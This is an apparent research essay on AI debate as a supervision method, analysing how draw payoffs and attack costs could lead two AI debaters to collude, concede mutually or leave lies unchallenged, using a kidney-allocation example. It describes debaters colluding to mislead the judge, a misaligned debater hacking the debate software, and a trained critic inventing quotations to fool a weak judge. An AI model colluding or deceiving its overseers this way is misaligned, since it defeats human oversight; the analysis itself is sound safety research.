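# Draw verdicts and collusion incentives in zero-sum AI debate

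## The debate game and what a draw means on an open moral question

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI, to address a limit of ordinary human feedback. A person can often judge an answer she could not have produced, but some answers have flaws too subtle for her to notice, which makes her approval unreliable. A second system rewarded for finding such flaws could point them out to her. If a supposed flaw isn't real, the first system can explain why, and the two can keep responding to each other until the dispute reaches something she can check.

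That game always has a winner and a loser. A judge might also want to declare a draw, meaning that neither debater has won. The reason is easiest to understand on open moral questions, where informed, careful people still disagree and there is no agreed answer to check a verdict against. Whether it is wise to allow draws depends on how they change the debaters' incentives, which are easiest to see in the game without draws.

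### The rules

In the simplest version there are five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The rewards are zero-sum: one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

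The judge follows a plain-language instruction. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The arguing in steps 3 to 5 mainly serves training. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, so the user gets the kind of answer that earned the most reward in the debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. Each picks the point most likely to defeat the other's case, until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii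 halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The hope is that one line of argument between two strong debaters is evidence about the lines they left out, much as one game of Go between two professionals is evidence about which of them is better.

The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Developers had already used self-play to build very strong systems for Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. In debate, self-play makes the opponent harder to beat at the same rate as the learner improves. It also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. OpenAI acknowledges in its plain-language page on *AI safety via debate* (2018) that there is no theoretical guarantee that self-play will find the best strategies in debate, or that the resulting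 statements will be correct.

The case for debate depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, then in equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own) both debaters should tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a debater who lied would lose. The paper presents the claim as something to test and reports one small test of it. Two programs could see a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels that the programs chose to reveal. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while in the debates the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. Later tests used human judges. In his 2024 talk *Empirical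 Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described a study in which people also played the debaters. Its judges were better calibrated after a debate than after hearing a single human adviser, though the study covered only one domain. Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes then ran similar tests with AI debaters, and human judges again did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

There is also a mathematical argument, and it leaves no room for a draw. Replace the human with a fast algorithm H that reads the question q and the statements and outputs a single bit, 1 if Alice's side is right and 0 if Bob's is. With one statement each, Alice wins if

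∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some x she can say to which Bob has no successful reply y. Add more turns and the formula grows more alternating layers. With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead this modest judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. The theorem is about questions that have an answer, and a judge whose whole output is one bit has no way to call the contest level.

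### One kidney, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who are a medical match for it. One is 25, has waited one year, and would gain 35 years of life from the transplant. The other is 60, has waited five years, and would gain 12 years. Alice answers that the kidney should go to the younger patient because the transplant would add more years of life. Bob answers that it should go to the older patient because it is fairer to choose whoever has waited longer.

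Debate can expose factual lies here. If Alice inflates 35 years to 50, Bob can produce the survival tables, and if Bob exaggerates the wait, Alice can point to the date his patient joined the list. On points like these, a lie is probably harder to sustain than to refute. But two competent debaters will settle them quickly, and then both will be telling the truth. The younger patient would gain more years, and the older one has waited longer. The debaters still have to argue about how much each fact should weigh, and the central claim doesn't cover that because it is about catching lies.

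Irving and colleagues had a similar worry, that many judgments require a person to combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They propose letting one debater summarise how the evidence adds up and letting the other attack any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly where the considerations combine by some simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Weighing years of life against years in a queue is clearly one of those other cases. The two have no agreed exchange rate, so Bob can attack any rate that Alice proposes, and Alice can attack any rate that he proposes.

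They also concede that it is easy to believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether an argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". OpenAI likewise asked for tests on value-laden questions, to see whether biased judges could still produce well-aligned behaviour. Both passages assume that the question has a right answer and that the judge's prejudice is the obstacle. Some moral questions are surely like that. But in the kidney case, people who have thought hard and have no obvious prejudice still disagree, and nobody has a known correct answer that would show whose sentiment is wrong.

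### Four situations that look like a draw

A judge might want to call the kidney debate a draw for any of four reasons, which are easy to confuse.

The judge may be unable to tell who is right. Perhaps Alice's case is better and a more experienced ethicist would see that, but this judge doesn't. Saying "I can't tell" is honest, and Irving and colleagues call honest ignorance fine but a debater's successful lies potentially disastrous. Strictly, though, "I can't tell" is an abstention, which becomes a draw only if the rules attach a payoff to it. A judge could honestly announce a draw on this ground so long as everyone understood it as a report of the judge's uncertainty and not a discovery about who should get kidneys.

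A draw may also mean that the considerations cannot be ranked, which is a much stronger claim and one about the question itself. In a small example from the 2018 paper, Alice argues that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To rebut her, Bob has to show an advantage of Bali that isn't opposed by any advantage of Alaska the judge finds incomparable with it. Being impossible to rank is also different from being exactly equal. If the two patients' claims were exactly equal, one extra month in the queue should be enough for the kidney to go to the older patient. But someone torn over the case may find that the extra month doesn't settle it. An honest draw of this kind would be useful, because the hospital would learn that the choice is open and that more argument along the same lines won't settle it. The judge can declare such a draw only if somebody has tried to rank the considerations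 and failed, which is why, in the 2018 paper, a debater should argue for ignorance and not merely plead it.

Both debaters may also give the same answer. Nobody assigns the sides, so Alice and Bob may both open with the 25-year-old. The judge can still pick a winner, since one of them may give a better reason or catch the other in a misstatement. If neither does better, a draw accurately describes the contest but badly misrepresents the question. The debaters' agreement on the younger patient doesn't show that the question is open. It doesn't settle the question either, because under self-play they are copies of one model and can easily share a mistake.

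Mutual concession is a different case, in which Alice grants that fairness in the queue is a reasonable thing to care about, Bob grants the same about years of life, and neither tries to refute the other. The judge learns something about how the debaters behaved but very little else. The judge could honestly declare a draw to report that nobody contested the point, but not to report that the considerations are impossible to rank, because nobody tested that.

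*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate experiments in the second half of 2019, describes rules under which each debater raises objections and the opponent may concede or challenge each one. A conceded objection becomes part of the conceding debater's own argument. If the debaters concede every objection before the debate reaches its depth limit, the organisers tell the judge to assume that any of those objections would more likely than not have held up, and the judge must still decide for one side. A debater can therefore lose after conceding. If the rules also allowed a draw, two debaters who both conceded might be able to end the debate without either losing.

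A debate in which both sides attacked hard and got nowhere may end with the debaters agreeing that reasonable people differ, and so may a debate in which neither side attacked at all. To tell the two apart, the judge has to look back through the transcript for attacks. Someone who sees only the verdict "draw" can't tell which kind of debate it was.

### Forcing a winner

The 2019 experiments avoided this problem by using questions with clear answers. Barnes and colleagues chose short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They required, among other things, that anyone who understood the problem could see that it clearly had one right answer. Several promising questions failed this test because the researchers, while constructing the dishonest side's case, found that a different answer was also fairly reasonable. They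 hoped to repair such questions by changing the set-up until only one correct answer remained. They could then set a target of judges finding the correct answer more than 90% of the time. In the kidney question, the lack of one clear answer isn't a flaw to repair, and it means there are no correct judgments to count. Adding facts could make the answer obvious, for example if the older patient had three months to live with or without the transplant, but that would be a different and easier question.

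A judge who must name a winner on an open question will probably choose the side they already favored. Suppose most judges favor the young. The debaters will learn this, and since each chooses its own answer, both may learn to open with the 25-year-old. Users of the finished system would then get a confident answer to an open question because most judges happened to prefer it. If the judges are evenly split, the reward is close to random, and training mostly reinforces whatever phrasing sways undecided judges.

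A judge who can award partial scores avoids some of this. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, with Bob getting −a. They do so for a different reason. When only winning counts, a debater who is behind has reason to gamble, for example by misleading the judge. However, a score of 0 on that scale is effectively a draw.

### A tie does not place the kidney

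After a draw, the hospital must still give the kidney to someone, and the kidney won't stay usable until the moral question is settled. The hospital therefore needs a second rule to choose the recipient, perhaps a lottery, time on the waiting list, or a doctor's discretion.

A reader commenting on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues made this point in general form. The reader's example was the question "Are viruses alive?", on which people made progress by studying the complications and giving up on a yes-or-no answer. A debate could likewise count "it's a tie" as a resolution. The reader suspected that the result might be "lots of uninformative ties", with the audience changing its views only on very easy questions. Giving up on a yes-or-no answer may not help with questions of value, because a person who decides that the word "right" is too vague to argue over still has to do either A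 or B.

How much a draw tells the hospital depends on how it comes about. If Alice and Bob have each seriously attacked the other's case and neither case has failed, the hospital learns something and can choose by lot with a fairly clear conscience. If they never tried, it learns nothing. The second kind of draw looks easier to produce, because attacking is risky. Bob may overreach by saying that years of life are a callous basis for choosing, and lose a debate he could have drawn. Granting that Alice has a point is much less risky if she grants the same in return, and she may well learn to, since she is a copy of the same model under the same rewards. They would not have to arrange this between them. Whether they also gain jointly from misleading the judge depends on whether their rewards still add up to the same total when the verdict is a draw. Either way, if a draw is safe, both debaters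 may aim for it, and the judge will hear that the question is too close to call whether or not it is.

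## Theory: when a draw gives both debaters a reason to collude

Whether a draw gives the debaters a reason to cooperate depends on the reward they receive for it. Suppose the winner of a debate receives 1 and the loser 0, and in a draw each debater receives d, the draw value. The two rewards then add up to 1 if someone wins and 2d if the debate is drawn. The game is constant-sum, meaning that this total is the same whatever the verdict, only if d = 1/2.

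The zero-sum game of the 2018 proposal is the special case where the debaters' rewards sum to zero. If the rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, then adding 1 to each and halving the result gives 1, 0 and 1/2. This change gives neither debater a reason to play differently.

### Why a constant total rules out a joint gain

Collusion is joint behaviour that gives both debaters a higher payoff than honest competition would, while making the judge less accurate. In a constant-sum game, the debaters' payoffs always add up to the same total, so they can't both gain by colluding.

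Write A for Alice's reward and B for Bob's, and suppose A + B = k after every possible debate. Let s be any way the two of them might play, including random choices and plans they have coordinated on. Average over everything that could happen under s:

E_s[A] + E_s[B] = E_s[A + B] = k.

The same holds for any other way of playing, t. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(E_t[A] − E_s[A]) + (E_t[B] − E_s[B]) = 0.

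So if switching from s to t raises Alice's expected reward, it lowers Bob's by the same amount, and no switch can raise both. The proof doesn't depend on the judge's abilities, so it holds even if the judge is gullible.

When d isn't 1/2, the total depends on how often the debaters draw. If p is the chance of a draw, the expected total is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2d = 1 + p(2d − 1).

When d is above 1/2, the debaters' total payoff grows as draws become more common, so they share an interest in drawing. When d is below 1/2, the total shrinks as draws become more common, so they share an interest in avoiding them.

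### Three draw values for one kidney

In the kidney debate, Alice argues for the younger patient and Bob for the older one. We assume the debaters are evenly matched, as self-play tends to make them, so each wins half of the decided debates.

| Draw value d | Total paid, decided debate | Total paid, draw | Average for each debater, decided | Reward for each debater, draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
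| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

A hospital that dislikes one-sided advocacy might set the value of a draw at 0.6 by having its judge reward both sides for balance. An agreed draw then gives each debater 0.1 more than the average payoff from a decided debate. Suppose Alice has inflated 35 years to 50, and Bob has stretched a five-year wait to nine. In a real contest, each would expose the other's false number, but here each can let it stand, call it a weighty consideration, and receive 0.6. The judge sees neither number challenged and reports that the case is too close to call.

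The bargain is less attractive to a debater who expects to win. If Alice would win 70% of decided debates, she has no reason to accept a draw worth 0.6. A certain draw is better for both debaters than a decided debate only if her chance of winning lies between 1 − d and d, here between 0.4 and 0.6. Self-play pushes the debaters towards the middle of that range. Even an unevenly matched pair could both gain by mixing wins with draws, though this would take more coordination. If Alice won 30% of the debates and they drew the rest, she would average 0.72 instead of 0.7, and Bob 0.42 instead of 0.3.

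At d = 1/2, the debaters gain nothing overall from the bargain. If Alice keeps quiet about Bob's nine years, she gives up a good chance of winning, and his silence about her 50 years can at best make up for that loss. When a draw would save Bob from a likely defeat, Alice has exactly as much reason to refuse it. However, evenly matched debaters are indifferent to a draw, so a small disadvantage to attacking or a dislike of risk could be enough to make them keep quiet and draw.

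At d = 1/3, a draw gives each debater a sixth of a win less than the average decided debate, so the two no longer have a reason to agree to draw. But this also discourages honest draws. If two debaters have argued hard and found that years of life and years of waiting can't be ranked, both would be better off on average if the judge believed they could be. The debaters could even arrange in advance which of them will win.

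### Flipping a coin instead

One might try to remove the problem by forbidding draws. When the judge can't choose between Alice and Bob, she flips a fair coin and gives the winner the full reward. Each debater's expected reward is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2,

which is what a draw with d = 1/2 pays. For a debater that maximises expected reward, the two rules are the same game. Any plan that would have led to a draw now leads to a coin flip worth just as much, so forcing a verdict in this way gives the debaters no new reason to challenge each other. It would matter to a debater that disliked risk, since the coin pays 0 or 1 and the draw pays a certain 1/2.

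Replacing a draw worth 0.6 to each debater with a coin flip helps because it restores the constant total. Setting the value of a draw, d, to 1/2 also restores it, and lets the judge report honestly that nobody won.

A judge's bias towards younger debaters changes how the payoff is split, but not the total. If she picks Alice, the younger debater, in 80% of the cases she finds unclear, Alice's expected payoff in each of those cases is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2. These still add up to 1, so the debaters have no joint gain from colluding.

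The debaters' rewards are also distinct from the choice of answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a formal model in which each debater receives a reward between −1 and 1 and the two rewards sum to zero. The user adopts the answer of the debater who scored higher, or picks at random if they tied. A tie therefore gives both debaters 0, and the random choice affects only the user. Likewise, the hospital could allocate the kidney by lottery after a draw without also deciding the debaters' rewards by lottery.

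### Rewarding both debaters for honesty

People have reason to want something like the premium for balance in the d = 0.6 case, because training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. An obvious fix is to reward both debaters when both behave honestly.

Irving and colleagues considered that fix and warned against it. It makes the game non-zero-sum, and nobody has a definition of honesty that could be written into the rewards beforehand. The judge can reward only statements that seem honest to her, so the two agents could collude on lies that sound consistent with each other. In the kidney debate, Alice and Bob might agree on a false survival table and each cite it. Consistency normally reassures a judge because she assumes an opponent would have objected to a lie, but the shared reward removes the opponent's reason to object.

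Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They say it could arise if the designer rewards both agents when both answers seem good, or penalises both when the debate is inconclusive. In the notation used here, the first case is a draw value d above 1/2 and the second is a draw value below 1/2.

### When the same debaters meet again

A shared interest in drawing doesn't guarantee that the debaters will draw. At d = 0.6, if Bob concedes and Alice attacks anyway, she may win and get 1 instead of the 0.6 from the bargain. Bob has the same temptation. If they meet only once, each may break the bargain because each expects the other to, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

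Repeated debates could make the bargain more stable. Irving and colleagues argue that even if agents use information from past debates, optimal play doesn't change as long as the game is zero-sum. A strategy that treats each debate as separate weakly dominates any equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that it never does worse. Bob can offer to go easy on Alice tomorrow if she goes easy on him today, but he would lose whatever she gained tomorrow.

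That protection disappears at d = 0.6, and a small calculation shows how much repetition the bargain needs. Assume that after each debate the same two debaters meet again with probability m, and that a single betrayal ends the cooperation for good. Keeping the bargain pays 0.6 per debate. Breaking it pays at most 1 today and 0.5 in every later debate. Keeping it is at least as good whenever

0.6 ≥ (1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5,

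which works out to m ≥ 0.8, or an average run of five debates. The debaters would need to remember earlier debates and care about later rewards. A training process that starts every debate afresh and scores it on its own wouldn't directly encourage either. Still, five is not a large number for systems that could hold thousands of debates.

### Kovařík's case for fully adversarial rewards

In July 2020 Kovařík set out a longer argument that seemingly helpful changes to the rewards can break debate. He starts with a single powerful optimiser, a system very good at maximising whatever quantity it is connected to. He assumes for the sake of argument that it won't escape or tamper with its reward, and that it maximises only the reward for its answer. We ask it a question, and the reward is 1 if we like the answer and 0 if we don't.

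This has two faults. First, we may be unable to tell a good answer from an excellent one. If the system suggests pancakes for dinner, they seem fine, but there may be foods we'd like better. Second, and more seriously, an answer can seem good to us and still have a flaw we can't see.

Kovařík fixes the first fault by running two copies of the AI and rewarding the one whose answer we prefer, or flipping a coin if we have no preference. This is easier to judge, just as it is easier to say that we prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla than to score vanilla out of ten. He fixes the second fault by having copy B look for flaws in copy A's answer. If B finds one, B gets 1 and A gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Combining the two fixes and letting A reply to B gives the debate game.

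Each repair works because one copy gains what the other loses. Kovařík then considers what happens if the designer penalises both agents for an inconclusive debate. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater would point out the flaw if confusing the judge led to a draw, but not if it counted as a loss for both debaters.

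He doesn't give the debater's starting chance of winning, but the example works if it is 50% and the 5% applies when the judge isn't confused. Staying silent is then worth 0.5, and speaking up is worth

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × d = 0.495 + 0.1d.

Speaking up is worth 0.495 at d = 0, so the flaw stays hidden, and 0.545 at d = 1/2. The break-even point is d = 0.05, so in this example the penalty does harm only when it is nearly total, and the debater would still speak up at d = 1/3. But if the flaw is harder to explain and the chance of confusion is 30%, speaking up is worth 0.535 at d = 1/2 and only 0.485 at d = 1/3, so the debater would stay silent at d = 1/3. Flaws that are hard to explain are probably common on moral questions, so a moderate penalty could suppress the objections that a judge most needs help with.

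Kovařík concludes that almost any departure from fully opposed rewards makes a debater choose between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting the total that the two of them split. To test a proposed change to the rewards, he suggests imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether it would give them a conflict of interest. His argument concerns debate as a safety check on an AI's answers. He accepts that penalising both sides for confusing people might improve an ordinary discussion, or a system meant to help the judge reason.

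One commenter on the argument objected that "winning the debate" isn't a precise physical quantity, so trained systems may instead pursue something that only correlated with winning during training, such as the voltage in a particular wire. Two systems that each wanted more voltage in its own wire could work together to persuade the human to connect both wires to a high-voltage supply. Kovařík agreed that this was an important problem but replied that it also arises for a single AI, and that designers shouldn't count on the second debater to solve it. He distinguished three tasks: making systems that want only to be chosen as the winner on the strength of their words, keeping them from jointly persuading the human to reward both, and ensuring that what they persuade the human of is safe and useful. His argument was about the second task, which non-zero-sum rewards undermine.

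The same commenter pointed out that two AIs with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they hold different beliefs. Kovařík accepted this and gave the example of an enemy who gladly helps someone eat a piece of chocolate because he thinks it is poison. The proof above doesn't cover this case either, because it averages both rewards over one set of probabilities. If Alice thinks a plan gives her a 70% chance of winning, and Bob thinks the same plan gives him a 70% chance, both will want it, although they can't both be right. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, which rules out most such cases unless the copies diverge during the debate.

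When asked which questions debate could handle safely, he put mathematical proofs at the safe end because he trusts people to judge them. He called hard philosophical questions "very likely unsafe" because human judgment on them is so fallible. The kidney question is surely closer to philosophy than to mathematics, so on his view opposed rewards are necessary for a trustworthy debate about it but far from sufficient.

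Later technical work has mostly kept the debaters' rewards opposed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a two-player zero-sum game and counts a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to the correct answer on almost all questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a mathematics experiment in which a judge prompt allows only two verdicts: Alice wins if her original answer is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains debaters on moral questions with an explicit payoff for draws, so the predictions for different values of d still rest only on arithmetic.

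### Balanced rewards can still produce an empty debate

Constant-sum rewards stop the debaters from gaining together, but they don't guarantee that the judge learns anything. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, the debaters can see a row of facts, each either 0 or 1, and debate whether the number of 1s is odd. Suppose there are six facts and each debater can reveal three. The judge starts out thinking every combination equally likely, so her estimate stays at 50% until she has seen all six. Each debater states an answer between 0 and 1 at the start, and does better the closer that answer is to the judge's final estimate and the further the opponent's answer is from it.

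Together, Alice and Bob could reveal all the relevant facts. But if Alice gives the true answer and Bob answers 1/2, he can withhold his share of those facts and reveal trivia instead. The judge's estimate then stays at 1/2, and Bob wins. The best strategy for both is therefore to answer 1/2, which is wrong because the truth is either 0 or 1. The debate ends in a draw and the question looks unresolvable, although six facts would have settled it. This happens without collusion, and changing the reward for a draw wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

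Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model competitive debate as a game in which each debater defends an assigned answer and wants only to be chosen. They show that this game always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the right answer, so in the worst case the judge does no better than without the debate. This result is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped judges, because those debaters may have reached a better equilibrium.

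Chen and colleagues also model debaters who are both rewarded for reaching agreement, which resembles a draw value above 1/2. These debaters filter out their disagreements, including ones that would have changed the judge's decision. This result supports the arithmetic, but they propose a third arrangement that is also non-zero-sum, in which each debater's reward rises as its messages reduce uncertainty about the true answer. They prove that this arrangement can't do worse than competition and does better if the messages are informative.

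The proof is less damaging to competitive debate than it sounds, because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibria of the other two arrangements. The proposed reward also has to be measured against a true answer. That is possible in the paper's error-detection tests, where the collaborative version outperformed the other two, but those tests prompted existing models to collaborate and didn't train them on the reward. A system trained to maximise the judge's impression of its informativeness would face the problem Irving and colleagues described, since it could earn the reward by merely seeming informative. The kidney question has no known true answer, so the reward could be based only on the judge's impression.

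### Shared goals and tampering

The constant-sum proof covers only the rewards a designer sets, not other goals the debaters may have. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between outer alignment, which concerns whether the training rewards favour the right behaviour, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system ends up pursuing that behaviour. Setting d = 1/2 is a matter of outer alignment.

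Suppose both debaters have come to prefer giving kidneys to the young, and each values that outcome at 0.2 of a win. A victory for the younger patient's side is worth 1.2 to its advocate and 0.2 to the opponent, or 1.4 in total, while a victory for the older patient's side is worth 1. If the debaters alternate sides and always let the younger patient's advocate win, each averages 0.7 per debate, compared with 0.6 from honest competition, even though the official rewards still add up to 1 in every debate. Copies of one model could easily share such a preference. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also acknowledges that its simple form of debate assumes real competition, whereas advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge.

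Tampering gets around the proof in a different way, by adding an outcome the designer never meant to allow. Irving and colleagues describe a misaligned Alice who hacks the debate's software from inside so that she and Bob both win forever. The debaters' rewards from each debate then total 2, more than any verdict could give them. Bob could win the current debate by reporting her, but he would give up an endless series of wins.

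Irving and colleagues are uneasy about relying on him to do so. They would like the debaters to stay honest throughout training, and debate to correct a debater that suddenly turns dishonest. If only the first holds, a large enough disturbance could make debate unsafe.

One partial defence is to limit what the debaters can gain from the outside world. *The "AI Debate" Debate* includes a proposal to put the human moderator in a sealed box and end the debate when the moderator leaves. The debaters couldn't increase their reward by tricking the moderator into running malicious code outside, because the result would be settled before the code ran. They could still mislead the moderator inside the box, and debaters that share a goal beyond the reward might still care about what happens after the moderator leaves.

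## Theory: why debaters may stop attacking each other even when rewards are balanced

Suppose the designer has avoided all of these problems. Each debater gets a reward of 1/2 for a draw, the two rewards always add up to 1, and each debater tries only to win. In the kidney debate, Bob has just granted that years of life are a reasonable basis for choosing a patient. Alice can grant in return that waiting time matters, which ends the debate in a draw, or she can try to refute him.

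### The gain from attacking

Let q be the chance that Alice wins by attacking an opponent who has conceded, and r the chance that the attack backfires and she loses. Otherwise the debate stays a draw. Let c be the attack cost, meaning whatever she gives up by attacking, in the same units as the reward. Conceding pays her d, the draw value. Attacking pays

q × 1 + r × 0 + (1 − q − r) × d − c.

Subtracting d gives her gain from attacking:

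q(1 − d) − r·d − c.

A debater who attacks gains 1 − d if the attack turns a draw into a win, loses d if it turns a draw into a loss, and loses a further c in every case. At d = 1/2 her expected gain is (q − r)/2 − c, so she benefits from attacking only if q exceeds r by more than 2c.

Suppose an attack has a cost of c = 0.06 and no risk of backfiring (r = 0). If q is 0.1, the gain from attacking is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. Alice and Bob face the same choice, and neither can gain by attacking while the other concedes, so mutual concession is stable. If q is 0.5, the gain is 0.25 − 0.06 = +0.19, so each does better by attacking and mutual concession is no longer stable. At this cost, conceding is better whenever an attack has less than a 12% chance of success. If the cost were also zero, any chance of success would justify an attack.

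Penalties like this exist in real training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics, one model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice is right. She receives the share of votes in her favour and Bob receives the rest, so the rewards from voting are constant-sum. But Bob also loses reward if his critique exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The researchers added the limit because, in early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, as the judge favoured wordy arguments. A penalty of 0.06 would equal about half of one vote. A critic who can make the point in 50 words avoids the penalty, but refuting a moral view probably takes more words than pointing out a slip in algebra.

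The same experiment had no safe way to concede. The default prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. But conceding tends to give Alice the votes, so a concession was worth close to 0 to Bob, and the gain from attacking was close to q − c. Late in training he rarely conceded, whichever prompt he received. He even quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority but occasionally won a vote or two. If conceding had earned him 1/2, he would have had much less reason to quibble.

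### Why attacks may fail on open moral questions

An attack's chance of success, q, can be high when the debater can demonstrate a flaw, such as Alice's inflated survival figure. If Bob has q = 0.9, attacking gains him 0.39. Attacks on how much weight each consideration deserves are less likely to succeed.

The judge probably already accepts that reasonable people disagree about the weights, so an objection to Bob's view changes very little. Alice has to show that his view is unreasonable, which is much harder, and his view may in fact be reasonable.

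A modest claim is also hard to refute. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. This rule is sensible for evidence, but it leaves Bob's opponent nothing to attack if Bob says that waiting time matters and admits that he can't say how much.

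Even a successful refutation may not change the verdict. In the 2018 proposal, a debater needs to expose only one bad argument to win, even if the opponent has made several other arguments. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. For example, a judge who feels sorry for a patient who has waited five years will probably still feel sorry after Alice corrects a detail of Bob's argument.

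Many moral objections also have a ready reply. Alice can say that time on the list partly reflects luck, such as how early a doctor made the referral. Bob can reply that being 25 is luck too. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar exchange in their formal model, where one debater reveals a fact that drives the judge's estimate to zero, the other reveals a second fact that restores it, and each has used up a turn. They present this as a way for a dishonest debater to stall until the judge runs out of patience. Because such objections can be answered but the last one gets no reply, q also depends on who speaks last. Mutual concession may therefore break down in the final statement, if a debater who has been agreeable until then attacks. Kovařík and Carey note that designers can randomise the order or have both debaters speak at once.

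Moral questions may raise r too. A judge who values open-mindedness may mark Alice down for attacking an opponent who has just been gracious to her. If q and r are both 0.1, her expected gain from attacking is zero, even before counting any other drawback.

However, q measures how easily the judge changes the verdict, not how good the attack is. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. The paper warns that where no objective truth is available, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. On moral questions, a gullible judge could therefore make q high for unfair attacks, and the debaters would attack each other constantly without informing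 anyone.

The opposite can happen when the judge rarely changes its verdict, even on mathematics. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely. So q can stay low even when a solution has a real flaw that the debater can spot.

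### How an attack cost creates a reason to collude

Alice and Bob can stop attacking each other without agreeing to. At q = 0.1 and c = 0.06, each concedes because conceding earns a slightly higher reward. If attacking carries no penalty, their silence isn't collusion, because their rewards add up to a constant and they can't both gain from it.

An attack cost changes this because it reduces one debater's reward without increasing the other's. The table shows the average payoffs to Alice and Bob at d = 1/2, r = 0 and c = 0.06, assuming they remain evenly matched when both attack.

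| What they do | Alice, Bob at q = 0.1 | Alice, Bob at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both concede | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Alice attacks, Bob concedes | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.69, 0.25 |
| Both attack | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.44 |

The debaters' payoffs sum to 1 if both concede but 0.88 if both attack, so they aren't constant-sum even though the judge's verdicts are. Each debater therefore gets 0.06 more from a joint draw than when both attack.

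Whatever the other does, each debater does better by conceding at q = 0.1 and by attacking at q = 0.5. At q = 0.5, both therefore attack and get 0.44, though each would get 0.50 if both conceded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one when a draw paid 0.6, although here a draw pays exactly 1/2.

Repeated debates could again hold a bargain together. On the same assumptions as for d = 0.6, with m as the chance that the pair meet again, keeping the bargain pays 0.50 per debate. Breaking it pays 0.69 today and 0.44 in every later debate. Keeping it is at least as good when

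0.50 ≥ (1 − m) × 0.69 + m × 0.44,

which gives m ≥ 0.76, or an average run of just over four debates. With a draw value of 0.6 and no attack cost, the figure was five. In this example, a modest length penalty makes collusion about as easy to sustain as a draw value that is clearly too high.

A designer could restore the constant total by adding Alice's penalty to Bob's reward and Bob's penalty to Alice's. Two attackers would then average 1/2 again, and they would have no joint reason to keep quiet. But Alice would still lose 0.06 for attacking, so at q = 0.1 she would still concede, and the judge would still hear no objections.

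### Debaters who dislike risk

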